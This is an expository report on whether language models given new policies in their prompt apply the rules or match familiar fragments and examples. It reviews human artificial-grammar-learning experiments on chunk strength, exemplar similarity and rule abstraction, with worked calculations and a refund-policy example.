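# Do language models abstract rules or memorise fragments when given new policies in context?

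## The question and the experiments behind it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. The people who deploy them often need them to follow rules that did not exist when their training ended, so they include those rules in the text the model receives. An online shop might instruct its assistant to refund any item returned within 30 days of delivery, unless the item was sold as "final sale". If the assistant then handles ten requests correctly, what has it learned, and will it also handle an unusual eleventh request correctly?

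Suppose the eleventh customer bought a final-sale kettle 35 days ago. It was faulty, so the shop replaced it with an ordinary one, which arrived five days ago, and she now wants to return the replacement. The policy entitles her to a refund. An assistant that applies the rule to the replacement will refund her, but one that has only learned to refuse whenever the words "final sale" appear will not. If the assistant copies its answer from the most similar earlier request, the outcome depends on which request that is. Any of these habits could have produced the same ten correct answers if the ten cases were ordinary.

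A prompt is the text a model receives, which can include instructions, documents, examples and the conversation so far. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the model processes these. How it processes them depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusted and that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. When the shop adds a returns policy to the prompt, the model's behaviour changes but its weights do not. Such a change is called in-context learning. "Policy" here means a set of rules about what is allowed or required, either written in the prompt or shown by examples there.

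"Memorise" can mean that a model reproduces material from its training data, such as a poem or a well-known exam question, or that it reuses pieces of its prompt, by matching a phrase in a new request to a phrase in the policy or repeating the answer attached to a similar example. The question about new policies concerns reuse of the prompt. Recall from training can still confound the experiments, because testing a model on a rule it has already seen gives no evidence about how it handles new ones. The letter strings discussed below have appeared in published articles for decades, so a researcher who tested a model on them could not assume that they were new to it.

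### Reber's experiment

Psychologists have studied a very similar problem in people since the 1960s. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces this work to a chance meeting between George Miller, a founder of cognitive psychology, and Arthur Reber, then a graduate student. Miller had been working with the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars, which are mathematical systems that generate sentences. These grammars looked so complicated that it was hard to see how a child could learn one. Arthur Reber set out to study that kind of learning in the laboratory with a much simpler invented grammar. He published the result in 1967 as "Implicit learning of artificial grammars".

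An artificial grammar is a made-up set of rules that decides which strings of letters or syllables are allowed. Reber's was a finite-state grammar, which can be drawn as a network of points, called states, joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a letter. To make a string, one enters the network at the start, follows arrows to the exit and writes down the letter on each arrow along the way. Schiff and Katan (2014), in *Does complexity matter*, describe the 1967 network closely enough to build a string by hand:

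1. From the starting state there are two arrows, T and V. Take V, which leads to state 3.
2. State 3 has an arrow marked X that loops back to state 3, and an arrow marked V that leads to state 4. Take the loop. The string is now VX.
3. Still in state 3, take V to state 4. The string is now VXV.
4. From state 4 there are again two arrows. P leads further into the network, and S leads to the exit. Take S.

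The result, VXVS, is a grammatical string, meaning that it obeys the grammar whether or not a learner has ever seen it. VXVV is ungrammatical because no arrow marked V leaves state 4. A string can go around the loop at state 3 any number of times, so this small network allows infinitely many strings. A list of permitted neighbouring letters could not replace the network, because the pair VV is legal at the start of VVS, which runs through states 3 and 4 to the exit, but illegal at the end of VXVV.

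Participants in such an experiment never see the network. They study a set of grammatical strings, usually under instructions to memorise them, without being told that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that a set of rules fixed the order of the letters, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow those rules. Usually half of the new strings do, so guessing should give about 50 per cent correct. Reber's students sorted roughly three in four correctly, according to Schiff and Katan's table, but could say little about the rules. Many later experiments reproduced both findings, although psychologists argued for decades about how much learners can report.

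*Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) describes the full procedure for a different network, which uses the letters M, R, T, V and X. The instructions began "This is a simple memory experiment." Participants then saw 20 strings of three to six letters on a screen, one at a time for five seconds each, and went through the whole set six times. After they were told about the rules, they judged 50 test strings, half of them grammatical, then judged the same strings again in a different order. They were right 65 per cent of the time. A second group, which had also studied 20 rule-breaking strings printed in red to mark them as wrong, did slightly worse, at 60 per cent, so seeing violations did not help people find the rule in this experiment.

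A score of 65 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because someone who knew the answer for 30 per cent of the strings and guessed the rest at random would get about the same score. If the participants had guessed whenever they lacked knowledge, they would have judged a string wrongly both times about as often as they judged it wrongly and then rightly. Dienes and colleagues found that double errors were more common, so participants were judging on some consistent basis that gave the wrong answer for some strings. This is one reason to look at the endorsement rate, the share of test items of one kind that a learner accepts, as well as the overall score, because a consistent error shows up as a high endorsement rate for a particular kind of ungrammatical string.

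Such modest scores are typical. Schiff and Katan gathered 56 experiments from 38 publications, based on ten different grammars. Accuracy ranged from 47 to 75 per cent, and the unweighted mean of the figures they list is about 60. Accuracy tended to fall as the grammar became more complex. They measured complexity by topological entropy, which is how quickly the number of permitted sequences grows with length, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.32 after they weighted the studies for precision. The score therefore depends on the grammar as well as on the kind of knowledge the learner has acquired.

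Even the 50 per cent baseline has to be used carefully. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* (2003) describes two experiments in which untrained people sorted the test strings. Their choices depended on features of the strings unrelated to training, while trained participants did not show these biases. Subtracting an untrained group's score from a trained group's score can therefore misstate how much the trained group learned.

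### Three explanations

Most psychologists accept that people learn something in these experiments, but they disagree about what. The simplest proposal is that people learn fragments, or chunks, which are short runs of adjacent symbols, usually pairs (bigrams) or triples (trigrams). Someone who has studied VXVT and VXVRX has seen VX and XV twice each and has never seen XX. A learner who relies on fragments accepts a new string if its parts look familiar and rejects it if any part looks odd. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) made the best-known case for this view. *Implicit Learning* (Perruchet, 2008) states the general idea behind it: rules leave statistical regularities in whatever they produce, and people adjust to those regularities. Later researchers scored each test string for chunk strength, the average number of times its fragments occurred in the training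 strings. In the shop example, the assistant that reacts to the words "final sale" is relying on a fragment.

Another possibility is that learners keep whole strings. Each stored string is an exemplar, which is one complete training item held in a person's memory or present in a model's prompt. The psychologist Lee Brooks proposed in 1978 that people store the strings without summarising them and judge a new string by its resemblance to the stored ones. They would accept the test string VXVRXR because it differs by a single letter from VXVRXV, which was on the study list. This learner extracts no general knowledge from the list, not even about pairs of letters, and compares strings only at the test. The shop assistant does the same when it looks for the most similar earlier request and repeats its outcome.

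Reber's own explanation was that people abstract the rules. He proposed that during study they learn the constraints the network imposes, store them in an abstract form and then apply them to new strings. Researchers have disagreed about what "abstract" should mean. Someone who knows that S may follow V at a certain point knows a rule, but that rule is still about S and V. Under a stricter definition, which this report uses from here on, an abstract rule is a relation between positions or roles that holds whatever symbols fill them. An example is "The last syllable repeats the one before it", which someone who had grasped it could apply to syllables they had never heard before. Experimenters test for this ability with transfer tests, which keep the rule the same but replace the symbols. The refund rule is also abstract in this sense, because it relates an item, its delivery date and its terms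 of sale, and applies to kettles and raincoats alike.

The explanations are compatible, since a person might use fragments for most strings and a remembered exemplar for a few. In *Theories of artificial grammar learning*, Pothos (2007) reviewed the competing accounts and the behavioural and neuroscientific evidence, and concluded that the field still lacked a satisfactory consensus. He recommended contrasting what are in effect the same three explanations: knowledge of rules, treated as independent of frequency; similarity to specific items; and knowledge of what tends to occur together.

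### Why an ordinary test cannot separate them

The problem with the standard experiment is that strings that obey a grammar also tend to share parts and to look alike as wholes. Perruchet points out that, unless the experimenter takes special care, grammatical test items resemble whole study items more than ungrammatical ones do. They also tend to share more fragments with the study items, because a grammar that forbids certain transitions keeps certain pairs of letters out of the study list.

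Dienes and colleagues printed all their strings, so the overlap can be counted. The five letters could form 25 pairs, of which 14 occur in the study list. All 25 grammatical test strings consist entirely of those 14 pairs, while 21 of the 25 ungrammatical strings contain at least one other pair. A sorter that accepted any string made up only of the 14 pairs would therefore get 46 of the 50 answers right, or 92 per cent. It would wrongly accept XTTTTV, TTVT, VRRRM and RRRXV, each of which opens with a pair that never opens a studied string. If the sorter also required one of the three legal openings (MT, MV and VX), it would score 100 per cent without any representation of the network.

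Remembering whole strings also helps on this test. Five of the grammatical test strings were repeats from the study list. Suppose a simple sorter stores the 20 studied strings and accepts a test string only if it matches one of them exactly or differs by one substituted letter. It would accept 16 of the 25 grammatical strings and fewer than half of the ungrammatical ones, scoring somewhat above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A learner can therefore beat chance by using fragments, whole strings or the rule, and even a perfect score would not show whether it had used fragments or the rule.

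A string on which the explanations disagree would help, and Reber's 1967 network supplies one. A learner who has studied VVS and VXVS is shown VXVV. All of its pairs (VX, XV and VV) are familiar, as is its opening, and it differs from VXVS by one letter. A learner who judges by pairs or by resemblance to whole strings should accept it. One who has learned the network correctly should reject it, because the second V leads to state 4 and no V leaves that state. A single string would prove little, since a learner may reject it by luck or for some reason that nobody thought of. Experimenters need many such items, and they need to vary familiarity and grammaticality separately.

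### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

At about the time these experiments began, the philosopher W. V. Quine drew a general distinction between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books use different rules but allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech because they describe it accurately, but each set guides only the boys who learned from it, because guiding "is a matter of cause and effect". Falling bodies likewise fit the law of falling bodies without being guided by it.

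Quine held that a rule guides a person only if the person knows it and can state it. By that standard, Reber's participants were not guided by the grammar, and neither are most native speakers of English. Chomsky and his followers held that speakers can follow a rule without being able to put it into words. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Asking speakers which sentences are well formed could not show which grammar they follow, since different grammars can allow the same sentences. The evidence would have to come from other behaviour, such as which transformations or inferences people accept.

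The same demand applies to language models, but it is easier to meet. Quine's two grammars agree on every possible sentence, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. A list of familiar pairs and a finite-state network often agree on the sentences in a particular test but differ on others, such as VXVV, so an experimenter who picks the right cases can use behaviour to tell them apart. Ten correct refunds show that the assistant's behaviour fits the policy on those ten. To say that the policy guides the assistant is to claim that the answer is caused by the conditions in the rule, not by some feature that usually accompanies them. It is sensible to drop Quine's requirement that the rule-follower can state the rule, because a system might apply a rule that it describes badly, or recite one that it does not apply.

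### Rules that are shown and rules that are told

Quine's schoolboys were given their rules in words, while Reber's participants saw only strings. In most artificial grammar research, experimenters show the rules through examples. Even when they give so-called explicit instructions, they typically tell participants that rules exist and ask them to look for them, without saying what the rules are. People who write policies for language models, by contrast, usually state in the prompt what the assistant must do, sometimes with a few worked examples.

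The finding that people rely on fragments when they have to discover a grammar is weak evidence about what a model does with a rule stated in plain English. A learner who sees only examples has to infer the rule, and many different rules are consistent with 20 strings. Stating the rule removes most of that uncertainty, but the learner still has to apply it, for example by deciding whether a replacement kettle counts as a final-sale item or which of two conflicting clauses takes priority. A person or a model can understand every word of the policy and still get such decisions wrong.

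The materials also differ. Reber chose meaningless letters so that participants would bring little relevant knowledge to the task. A policy is written in ordinary language about refunds, weapons or medical advice, and training has already shaped how a model responds to those words. That can help the model apply a sensible rule but interfere with a strange one. People must also rely on memory during the test, because the study strings are no longer on screen, and remembering 20 whole strings is hard. A model's policy and examples normally stay in the prompt while it answers, so it can refer to whole examples without having to memorise them.

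The logic of the experiments still applies despite these differences. An assistant given a policy can still answer by matching a phrase or by copying the verdict on a similar worked example. On ordinary requests, its answers will look the same as those of an assistant that applies the rule. On an unusual request, their answers may differ, whether the rule was given in words or through examples.

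## Judging new cases by familiar fragments

A learner who judges new strings by their fragments needs to remember only pairs and triples and roughly how often each one occurred. The same few fragments recur throughout a study list, so a learner can learn many of them in ten minutes.

### Calculating chunk strength

Chunk strength puts a number on how familiar a string's fragments are. It is the average training count of all the bigrams and trigrams in the string:

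chunk strength = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of fragments in the test string, and each f is the number of times one of those fragments appeared in training. A string of L letters has L − 1 bigrams and L − 2 trigrams, so n equals 2L − 3.

Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, illustrate the measure with the string XXVXJ, which has seven fragments. To keep the counting short, suppose a learner has studied only four invented strings: XXVT, XXVJ, XVXJ and VXJJ.

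| Fragment of XXVXJ | Occurrences in the four strings |
|---|---|
| XX | 2 |
| XV | 3 |
| VX | 2 |
| XJ | 2 |
| XXV | 2 |
| XVX | 1 |
| VXJ | 2 |

The counts add up to 14, so the chunk strength is 14 ÷ 7, or 2. Replacing the V with a T gives XXTXJ. Five of the seven fragments contain the T, and the learner has seen none of them. Only XX and XJ keep their counts, so the chunk strength drops to 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. Ungrammatical strings usually score lower because one wrong letter makes every fragment that includes it unfamiliar.

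However, some ungrammatical strings score very well. XXV contains XX, XV and XXV, so its strength is 7 ÷ 3, or 2.33. That is higher than the strength of XXVXJ, although none of the four studied strings ends in V. The same thing happened with Knowlton and Squire's real materials. Measured against their 23 training strings, XXVXJ had a strength of 10.4, while the ungrammatical XXV had 12.3, the highest of all 32 test strings. XXV is the beginning of several grammatical strings, including XXVXJ, and breaks the grammar only by stopping too soon. Chunk strength does not depend on where a fragment appears in a string. It is also an average, so a few very common fragments can make up for one that never occurred.

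Learners might instead track transitional probabilities, meaning how likely one letter is to follow another, as Poletiek and Wolters (2009) propose in *What is learned about fragments in artificial grammar learning?*. These probabilities can rank pairs differently from counts. In the invented list, XV occurs three times and VX twice, but V follows X in only three of seven cases, while X follows V in two of four, so VX is more predictable. Franco and Destrebecqz (2012), in *Chunking or not chunking?*, found that the conditions of learning affect which kind of knowledge people acquire. Their participants touched targets that appeared on a screen in repeating sequences. When cues marked where each sequence ended, people learned the sequences as units. Without the cues, transitional probabilities strongly influenced their performance. Either way, the learner's knowledge concerns particular letters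 and their neighbours. Language models have components called induction heads that do something related, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it.

### Studying pairs instead of strings

If fragments are enough, people who have never seen a whole string should be able to do the test. Perruchet and Pacteau tested this in the first of the three experiments in *Synthetic grammar learning*. For ten minutes, 59 psychology students studied 20 grammatical strings, while another 30 studied a list of 51 separate letter pairs. The list had the same total number of letters as the strings, and the pairs appeared in nearly the same proportions. XV, for example, made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings and 4 of the 51 in the list. Nobody could reconstruct the network from such a list. All the students then judged the same 50 strings twice.

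The students who had memorised whole strings scored 63.3 per cent, those who had studied them while looking for rules scored 60.2 per cent, and the pair students scored 57.2 per cent. Sixteen of the 100 test items began with a letter that cannot start a grammatical string, and the pair students were at a disadvantage on these because a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can start a string. On the other 84 items, the string students averaged 59.3 per cent and the pair students 61.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

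This shows that knowledge of pairs is enough for a normal score, but not that the string students used pairs. The comparison also favoured the pair students in one respect. Before the test, the experimenters told them that half the strings consisted entirely of pairs from their list and that the other half contained new combinations, so unlike the string students, they knew exactly what to check.

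The test was also poorly suited to detecting finer knowledge, because only one of its ungrammatical strings, VRRRM, had both a legal first letter and only legal pairs. For their second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau therefore wrote 24 ungrammatical strings that contained an illegal pair and 24 that contained only legal pairs, one of them in the wrong place. MXVT contains an illegal pair, because MX does not occur in any studied string. In MTVX, the pairs MT, TV and VX all occur in the studied strings, but the grammar does not allow VX at that point. Of the 117 students, 56 studied grammatical strings and the rest studied scrambled ones.

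Each student's score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing should give a score of about zero. Students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 on illegal pairs but only 7.0 on misplaced ones, while those who had studied scrambled strings scored close to zero on both. The students who studied grammatical strings had therefore mostly learned which pairs were allowed, but also a little about where pairs belong. Their knowledge of position seemed to concern the beginnings of strings, since they scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later. Perruchet and Pacteau made this last comparison after the fact and considered it only suggestive.

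In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated all 25 possible pairs from 1 (certainly absent from the strings) to 6 (certainly present). On average, they rated pairs that had occurred 4.4 and the others 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau used each student's ratings to simulate judgements of the 84 items from the first experiment, rejecting any string that contained a pair the student had not recognised. These simulated judgements gave a difference score of 18.9, compared with 17.2 for the students who had actually judged those strings.

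The match is impressive, with two reservations. The researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as "unrecognised", and did the same with ratings of 3 for students who would otherwise have rejected fewer than a quarter of the strings. They chose this adjustment because a fixed cut-off produced too few or too many rejections, so the simulation's overall rejection rate was right partly by design. They also compared averages from different groups of students, so the simulation and the real judges could have reached similar totals while disagreeing about individual strings.

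Perruchet and Pacteau concluded that conscious knowledge of letter pairs accounts for performance on a typical grammar test. In a later article, *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, they accepted that knowledge of bigrams and trigrams could formally be called abstract, since it summarises many strings, but denied that it results from any active process of abstraction. Such knowledge does not meet the stricter definition of an abstract rule, because it applies only to the letters the learner has seen.

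### Holding chunk strength constant

Knowlton and Squire tested whether people can still tell grammatical from ungrammatical strings when chunk strength doesn't help. They used 16 grammatical test strings with a mean chunk strength of 7.2 and 16 ungrammatical ones with a mean of 7.0. To match the means, they had to include some grammatical strings made of rare fragments and some ungrammatical strings made of common ones. Half the strings of each kind had high chunk strength and half had low.

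Eleven of their participants had amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampal formation or the diencephalon, two regions deep in the brain. People with this kind of amnesia have great difficulty consciously remembering recent events but can still learn in other ways. The 18 controls were of similar age and education. Everyone went through the 23 training strings twice, seeing each string for three seconds and then writing it down from memory. Five minutes later they judged the test strings by "gut feeling". The table gives the percentage of each kind of test string that they endorsed.

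| Test strings | Controls | Amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, high chunk strength | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Grammatical, low chunk strength | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Ungrammatical, high chunk strength | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Ungrammatical, low chunk strength | 28.1 | 30.7 |

Overall, controls accepted 63.5 per cent of the grammatical strings and 41.5 per cent of the ungrammatical ones, while patients accepted 62.5 and 43.8 per cent. If people had relied only on chunk strength, they would have accepted both kinds equally often. But controls didn't rely only on the grammar either, since they accepted ungrammatical strings almost twice as often when their fragments were common. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people use knowledge of both the grammar and the fragments.

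The gap between grammatical and ungrammatical strings varies, though. For controls it is about 10 percentage points at high strength and 34 at low strength, partly because the ungrammatical strings contained two types of error. Some had a fragment that the grammar never produces, and others had legal fragments in illegal places. Knowlton and Squire found that when the fragments were common and legal but misplaced, controls endorsed 60.0 per cent of the strings, close to the 64.6 per cent for comparable grammatical strings. Among low-strength strings, they endorsed 41.7 per cent of those with legal but misplaced fragments and 25.0 per cent of those with an illegal fragment. The average for all low-strength ungrammatical strings was 28.1 per cent, so most of them must have contained an illegal fragment. A learner who tended to reject strings with unfamiliar fragments would therefore produce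 much of the 34-point gap without knowing the grammar, but not all of it, because controls also rejected most of the low-strength strings whose fragments were legal but misplaced.

The second experiment tested awareness. Nine of the patients and 12 new controls studied strings in the same way and then saw 46 isolated pairs and triples, half of which had occurred in the strings. Controls recognised them with 67.4 per cent accuracy and patients with 57.7 per cent, only marginally better than guessing. Since patients had sorted strings as well as controls did, Knowlton and Squire inferred that the fragment knowledge behind the sorting is not the conscious kind that Perruchet and Pacteau had measured. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on nine people who had poor recognition rather than none. Knowlton and Squire did not simulate grammar judgements from the patients' answers, which would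 have shown whether such weak memory could produce a sorting accuracy of 59 per cent. Both pairs of researchers agree that common fragments make people more willing to accept a string, and this matters more for language models than the argument about awareness.

Knowlton and Squire knew that chunk strength might not capture everything specific to the training strings. In their third experiment they changed the letters between study and test, so that familiar fragments could not help directly. Nine patients and 14 controls each took part in four sessions with four different grammars, two of them with new letters at the test. These are the percentages they judged correctly:

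| Grammars | Controls, same letters | Controls, new letters | Patients, same letters | Patients, new letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D (first two sessions) | 59.9 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| A and B (last two sessions) | 65.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 57.3 |

Every score was reliably above 50 per cent. Scores were three to five points lower with new letters, which fits the idea that people know something about particular letters and something that does not depend on them. Knowlton and Squire thought the second kind of knowledge probably concerned where letters may repeat or alternate, for example that one doubled letter cannot follow another. That would count as a modest abstract rule under the strict definition. Other researchers have argued that people can pass transfer tests by drawing analogies between new fragments and remembered ones. Perruchet and Pacteau had already pointed out that any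 abstraction might take place during the test rather than during study.

### How fragments might form and combine

Chunk strength, a measure that experimenters calculate, does not explain how a learner acquires fragments or uses them to reach a verdict. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson offered an explanation in 1990 with a computer model called competitive chunking. *Two ways of learning associations* (Boucher and Dienes, 2003) describes a network version of the model, using the string MTVR as an example.

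The model starts with four separate letters and tries to join neighbours into chunks, then to join those chunks into larger ones. It might turn MTVR into (MT)VR, then (MT)(VR), and finally ((MT)(VR)), a single chunk that covers the whole string. Each chunk has a strength that grows with use and fades with time:

strength = T₁⁻ᵈ + T₂⁻ᵈ + …

Each T is the time since one past use of the chunk, and d is a decay rate between 0 and 1. With d at 0.5, a chunk used one and four time units ago has a strength of 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. Whether the model can use a chunk at a given moment is partly a matter of luck. The probability depends on the chunk's support, which is the average strength of its parts:

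probability = (1 − e^(−c × support)) ÷ (1 + e^(−c × support))

The constant c sets how strongly a chunk's support affects its probability of being used. With c at 0.5, the value Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found to fit their data well, a support of 1 gives a probability of 24 per cent and a support of 4 gives 76 per cent. Chunks compete for letters, which gives the model its name. If several chunks are available, the model forms the strongest, and its letters are no longer free for competing chunks. For example, once the model has formed (MT), it can't use the same T to form (TV).

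During study, the model creates a new chunk whenever it gets stuck before reducing a string to one piece. At the test it creates no chunks and simply stops when it can join nothing more. The familiarity of the string then depends on n, the number of pieces left:

familiarity = e^(1 − n)

Servan-Schreiber notes in *Classification of Dot Patterns with Competitive Chunking* that the competitive chunking model reproduced human learning of an artificial grammar just by memorising example strings. The more familiar a string is, the more likely the model is to classify it as grammatical. A string that the model combines into one chunk has a familiarity of 1, compared with 0.37 for a string left as two chunks and 0.05 for one left as four separate letters. Servan-Schreiber also extended the model to random patterns of dots.

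The judgement depends on how many pieces remain, not directly on how strong the chunks are. Boucher and Dienes therefore expect such a learner to react more to a pair that never occurred in training than to frequency differences among pairs that did. Knowlton and Squire's results partly fit this expectation. Their controls accepted grammatical strings equally often whether the fragments were common or rare, and readily rejected strings with an illegal fragment. But frequency still affected their judgements of both types of ungrammatical string.

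Boucher and Dienes also give an example of an equivalence that a chunk learner cannot represent. Suppose that three pairs, AB, MB and VT, all lead to the same state in a grammar, and that either X or M may come next. The chunk learner has to store six separate chunks, from ((AB)X) to ((VT)M), with nothing connecting them. If it then saw R after AB, it would have no reason to expect R after MB or VT, whereas a learner who had worked out that the three pairs are equivalent would expect it.

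Boucher and Dienes compared the competitive chunking model with a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that learns to predict the next letter. They tested both on material in which one letter could precede several others, and on material in which the likely successor changed halfway through training. In both cases human judgements resembled the chunking model's and not the network's. Evidence on how chunks grow is less favourable to the model. In *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning*, people divided letter strings into whatever groups seemed natural, before and after studying strings from the same grammar. After study they used fewer different groups, but the groups were no larger. Under competitive chunking we would expect larger groups, because the model builds bigger chunks out of smaller ones as it practises.

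### Position, edges and the remaining effect

When people prefer grammatical strings to ungrammatical ones of equal chunk strength, the preference may seem to come from knowledge of rules. *Associative chunk strength in artificial grammar learning* (Meulemans and Van der Linden, 1997) reported an apparent switch from fragment knowledge to rule knowledge. After studying a few strings, participants favoured test strings with common fragments. After studying most of the strings that the grammar allowed, they favoured grammatical strings, and chunk strength no longer had any effect.

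Johnstone and Shanks re-examined those materials in 1999. Kinder and Assmann (2000), in *Learning artificial grammars*, report that they found the grammatical test strings had more of their fragments in the same positions as during training. In the invented list, VXJ begins at the first letter of VXJJ and at the second letter of XVXJ. In XXVXJ it begins at the third, where no studied string has it, but chunk strength still counts it as fully familiar. Using multiple regression, which estimates the influence of each feature while holding the others constant, Johnstone and Shanks found that participants had relied mainly on whether fragments stood in new positions. Boucher and Dienes add that, in those materials, knowing the positions of trigrams amounts to knowing four-letter fragments. Participants who seemed to switch to rules could therefore have been using longer fragments.

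Kinder and Assmann then repeated two of the experiments with German students, 20 in each, and asked for a confidence rating with every judgement. Repeating Knowlton and Squire's first experiment produced much the same pattern of endorsements. Four features predicted the ratings in the regression: whether the string was grammatical, whether it began with a familiar letter, its chunk strength, and whether its pattern of repeated letters had occurred in training.

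The first letter is an obvious clue, since every training string began with X or V and two of the ungrammatical test strings, JXVT and TVJ, did not. But it cannot fully explain the results of the original experiment. Controls endorsed 41.5 per cent of the ungrammatical strings, whereas they would have endorsed about 56 per cent if they had always rejected those two and treated the other 14 exactly like grammatical strings.

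When Kinder and Assmann added the presence of individual letters to the regression, grammaticality was no longer a significant predictor, and they concluded that there was no evidence of rule learning. This is a weak basis for that conclusion, because the weight for grammaticality barely changed, from 0.119 to 0.102, while its p-value rose from .047 to .079. Chunk strength and the repetition pattern also lost significance, but that is not good evidence that people ignore fragments. With 13 overlapping features and only 32 test strings, the regression could reveal little about any one feature.

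The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Kinder and Assmann counted a familiar pattern of repetitions as a surface feature of the string, whereas Knowlton and Squire had proposed that people's abstract rules most likely consist of knowledge about repetitions. Such a pattern is a relation between positions that holds whatever the letters are, so a learner who uses it has gone beyond stored letter fragments, even without knowing anything about the network.

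A stronger result came from the other repetition, which used the 125 training strings from one of Meulemans and Van der Linden's experiments. This time the students endorsed ungrammatical strings more often than grammatical ones, which they would not have done by applying the rules. Two letters were rare in training and appeared more often in the grammatical test strings (31 occurrences against 24), so students who distrusted rare letters would have rejected grammatical strings more often. Allowing for single letters halved the reversed effect but did not remove it, so some other feature that Kinder and Assmann had not identified also contributed. If uncontrolled features can produce a preference for ungrammatical strings, they can just as easily produce one for grammatical strings.

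Kinder and Assmann also used the confidence ratings to test Reber's suggestion that people either know whether a string is grammatical or guess. If he was right, a plot of correct acceptances against mistaken ones, with a point for each level of confidence, should form a straight line. If people judge by degrees of familiarity, the plot should form a smooth curve. The results fitted the curve. This counts against all-or-none rules, but someone who applies a few half-learned rules with varying confidence could produce the same curve.

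Nieuwenhuis, Folia and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Promotes the Extraction of Grammatical Rules*, matched grammatical and ungrammatical strings on overall chunk strength and on the strength of the fragments at the beginning and end. Their 81 participants studied 100 strings and were tested 15 minutes, 12 hours or 24 hours later. Every group favoured strings with common fragments, but only the two groups that had slept between study and test also favoured grammatical strings overall. Grammaticality had no overall effect among people who had stayed awake, including those tested after 15 minutes. Knowlton and Squire, who had not matched the edges of their strings, had found a clear effect after five minutes. The two experiments also differed in grammar and string length, so the edges may not fully explain the different results.

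Nieuwenhuis and colleagues interpret the change after sleep as rule abstraction. The change is good evidence that people learned something beyond the average strength of letter pairs and triples. But the matching did not cover where fragments appeared in the string or fragments of four or more letters, and these features had overturned the earlier case for rules.

Anyone who tests a language model on a new policy faces the same problem. A researcher might write refund requests that all share the same number of phrases with the policy, half of them deserving a refund. If the undeserving customers always mention the terms of sale in their first sentence and the deserving ones mention them later, the assistant can score perfectly from the phrase's position alone. The researcher can control for position, and then for longer phrases, but can never be sure of having thought of every feature. The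 alternative is to choose a rule that can't be inferred from short fragments. Biconditional grammars, in which letters far apart in a string must be partners, are an attempt to do this.

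## Judging new cases by resemblance to remembered ones

In 1978, Lee Brooks proposed that people judge new strings by comparing them with remembered ones. His proposal was also an account of how people learn categories in general. On this account, people call a new animal a dog because it reminds them of a particular dog they have seen, without comparing it to a definition or an average dog. Hannah (2005), in *Feature Representations and Analytic/Nonanalytic Processing*, notes that Brooks meant overall resemblance between whole items.

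### Brooks's experiment

Brooks designed a task in which people could hardly have abstracted the rules while they studied, as Dorken (1992) describes in *An Episodic-Processing Account of Implicit Grammar Learning*. Participants memorised strings from two grammars, each string paired with a city or an animal. Half the strings from each grammar went with cities and half with animals, so this division did not reveal the grammar. However, the cities and animals paired with one grammar were all from the New World, and those paired with the other were all from the Old World. Participants noticed the division between cities and animals but not the one between Old and New World, which Brooks pointed out only just before the test. They could then sort new strings into the Old World and New World groups.

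People who don't know that there are two categories can't work out a separate set of rules for each. Brooks concluded that they compared new strings with remembered ones during the test. The string MRMRV might remind someone of MRRMRV, which went with Vancouver. Vancouver is in the New World, so MRMRV probably belongs there too. A control group studied the same strings with the New World and Old World words assigned at random, and could not tell the grammars apart. If people abstracted grammars automatically from the strings, this group should have been able to tell them apart too.

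The experiment shows that remembered strings can be enough for judging new ones, at least when people have had to learn each string individually. Arthur Reber and his colleague Rhianon Allen accepted this but argued that people who only look at the strings abstract the rules instead. In their comparison, people who had learned pairs were better at recognising old strings than people who had only observed them, but worse at classifying new ones. The people who had learned pairs were also ten times as likely to justify a decision with the words "it reminds me of".

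In *The Implicit Learning of Structure* (1983), Brooks's student John Vokey offered another explanation, which he called breadth of transfer. People who remember strings vaguely will find more new strings familiar than people who remember them precisely and notice how similar strings differ. Both of Reber and Allen's groups could therefore have relied on remembered strings, with one group generalising more widely than the other.

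### Two measures of resemblance

The simplest way to measure how similar two strings are is to count the positions at which their letters differ. VXRRR and VXRRM differ at one position, while VXRRR and VXTVX differ at three. The count can be misleading when the strings have different lengths. Deleting one R from MRRMRV gives MRMRV, but when the two are aligned from the left, they differ at the third, fourth and fifth positions, and one letter is left over.

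A learner with many stored strings also needs a way to combine the comparisons. The generalised context model, which Robert Nosofsky developed from earlier work by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, first converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model then adds up the similarities between the new item and the stored ones. *Unconfounding Similarity and Rules in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Bailey and Pothos, 1998) uses a version for learners who have studied only grammatical items, in which the probability of accepting a new item depends on this total.

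Take the test string VXRRR and three strings from the study list that Dienes and colleagues used. With differing letters as the distance and c set to 1, the similarities are:

| Stored string | Letters that differ from VXRRR | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VXRRM | 1 | 0.368 |
| VXVRX | 2 | 0.135 |
| VXTVT | 3 | 0.050 |

The total is 0.553. The ungrammatical test string VXRRT scores higher, at 0.639, because it ends in the same letter as VXTVT. A learner who had stored only these three strings would be more inclined to accept the ungrammatical string than the grammatical one.

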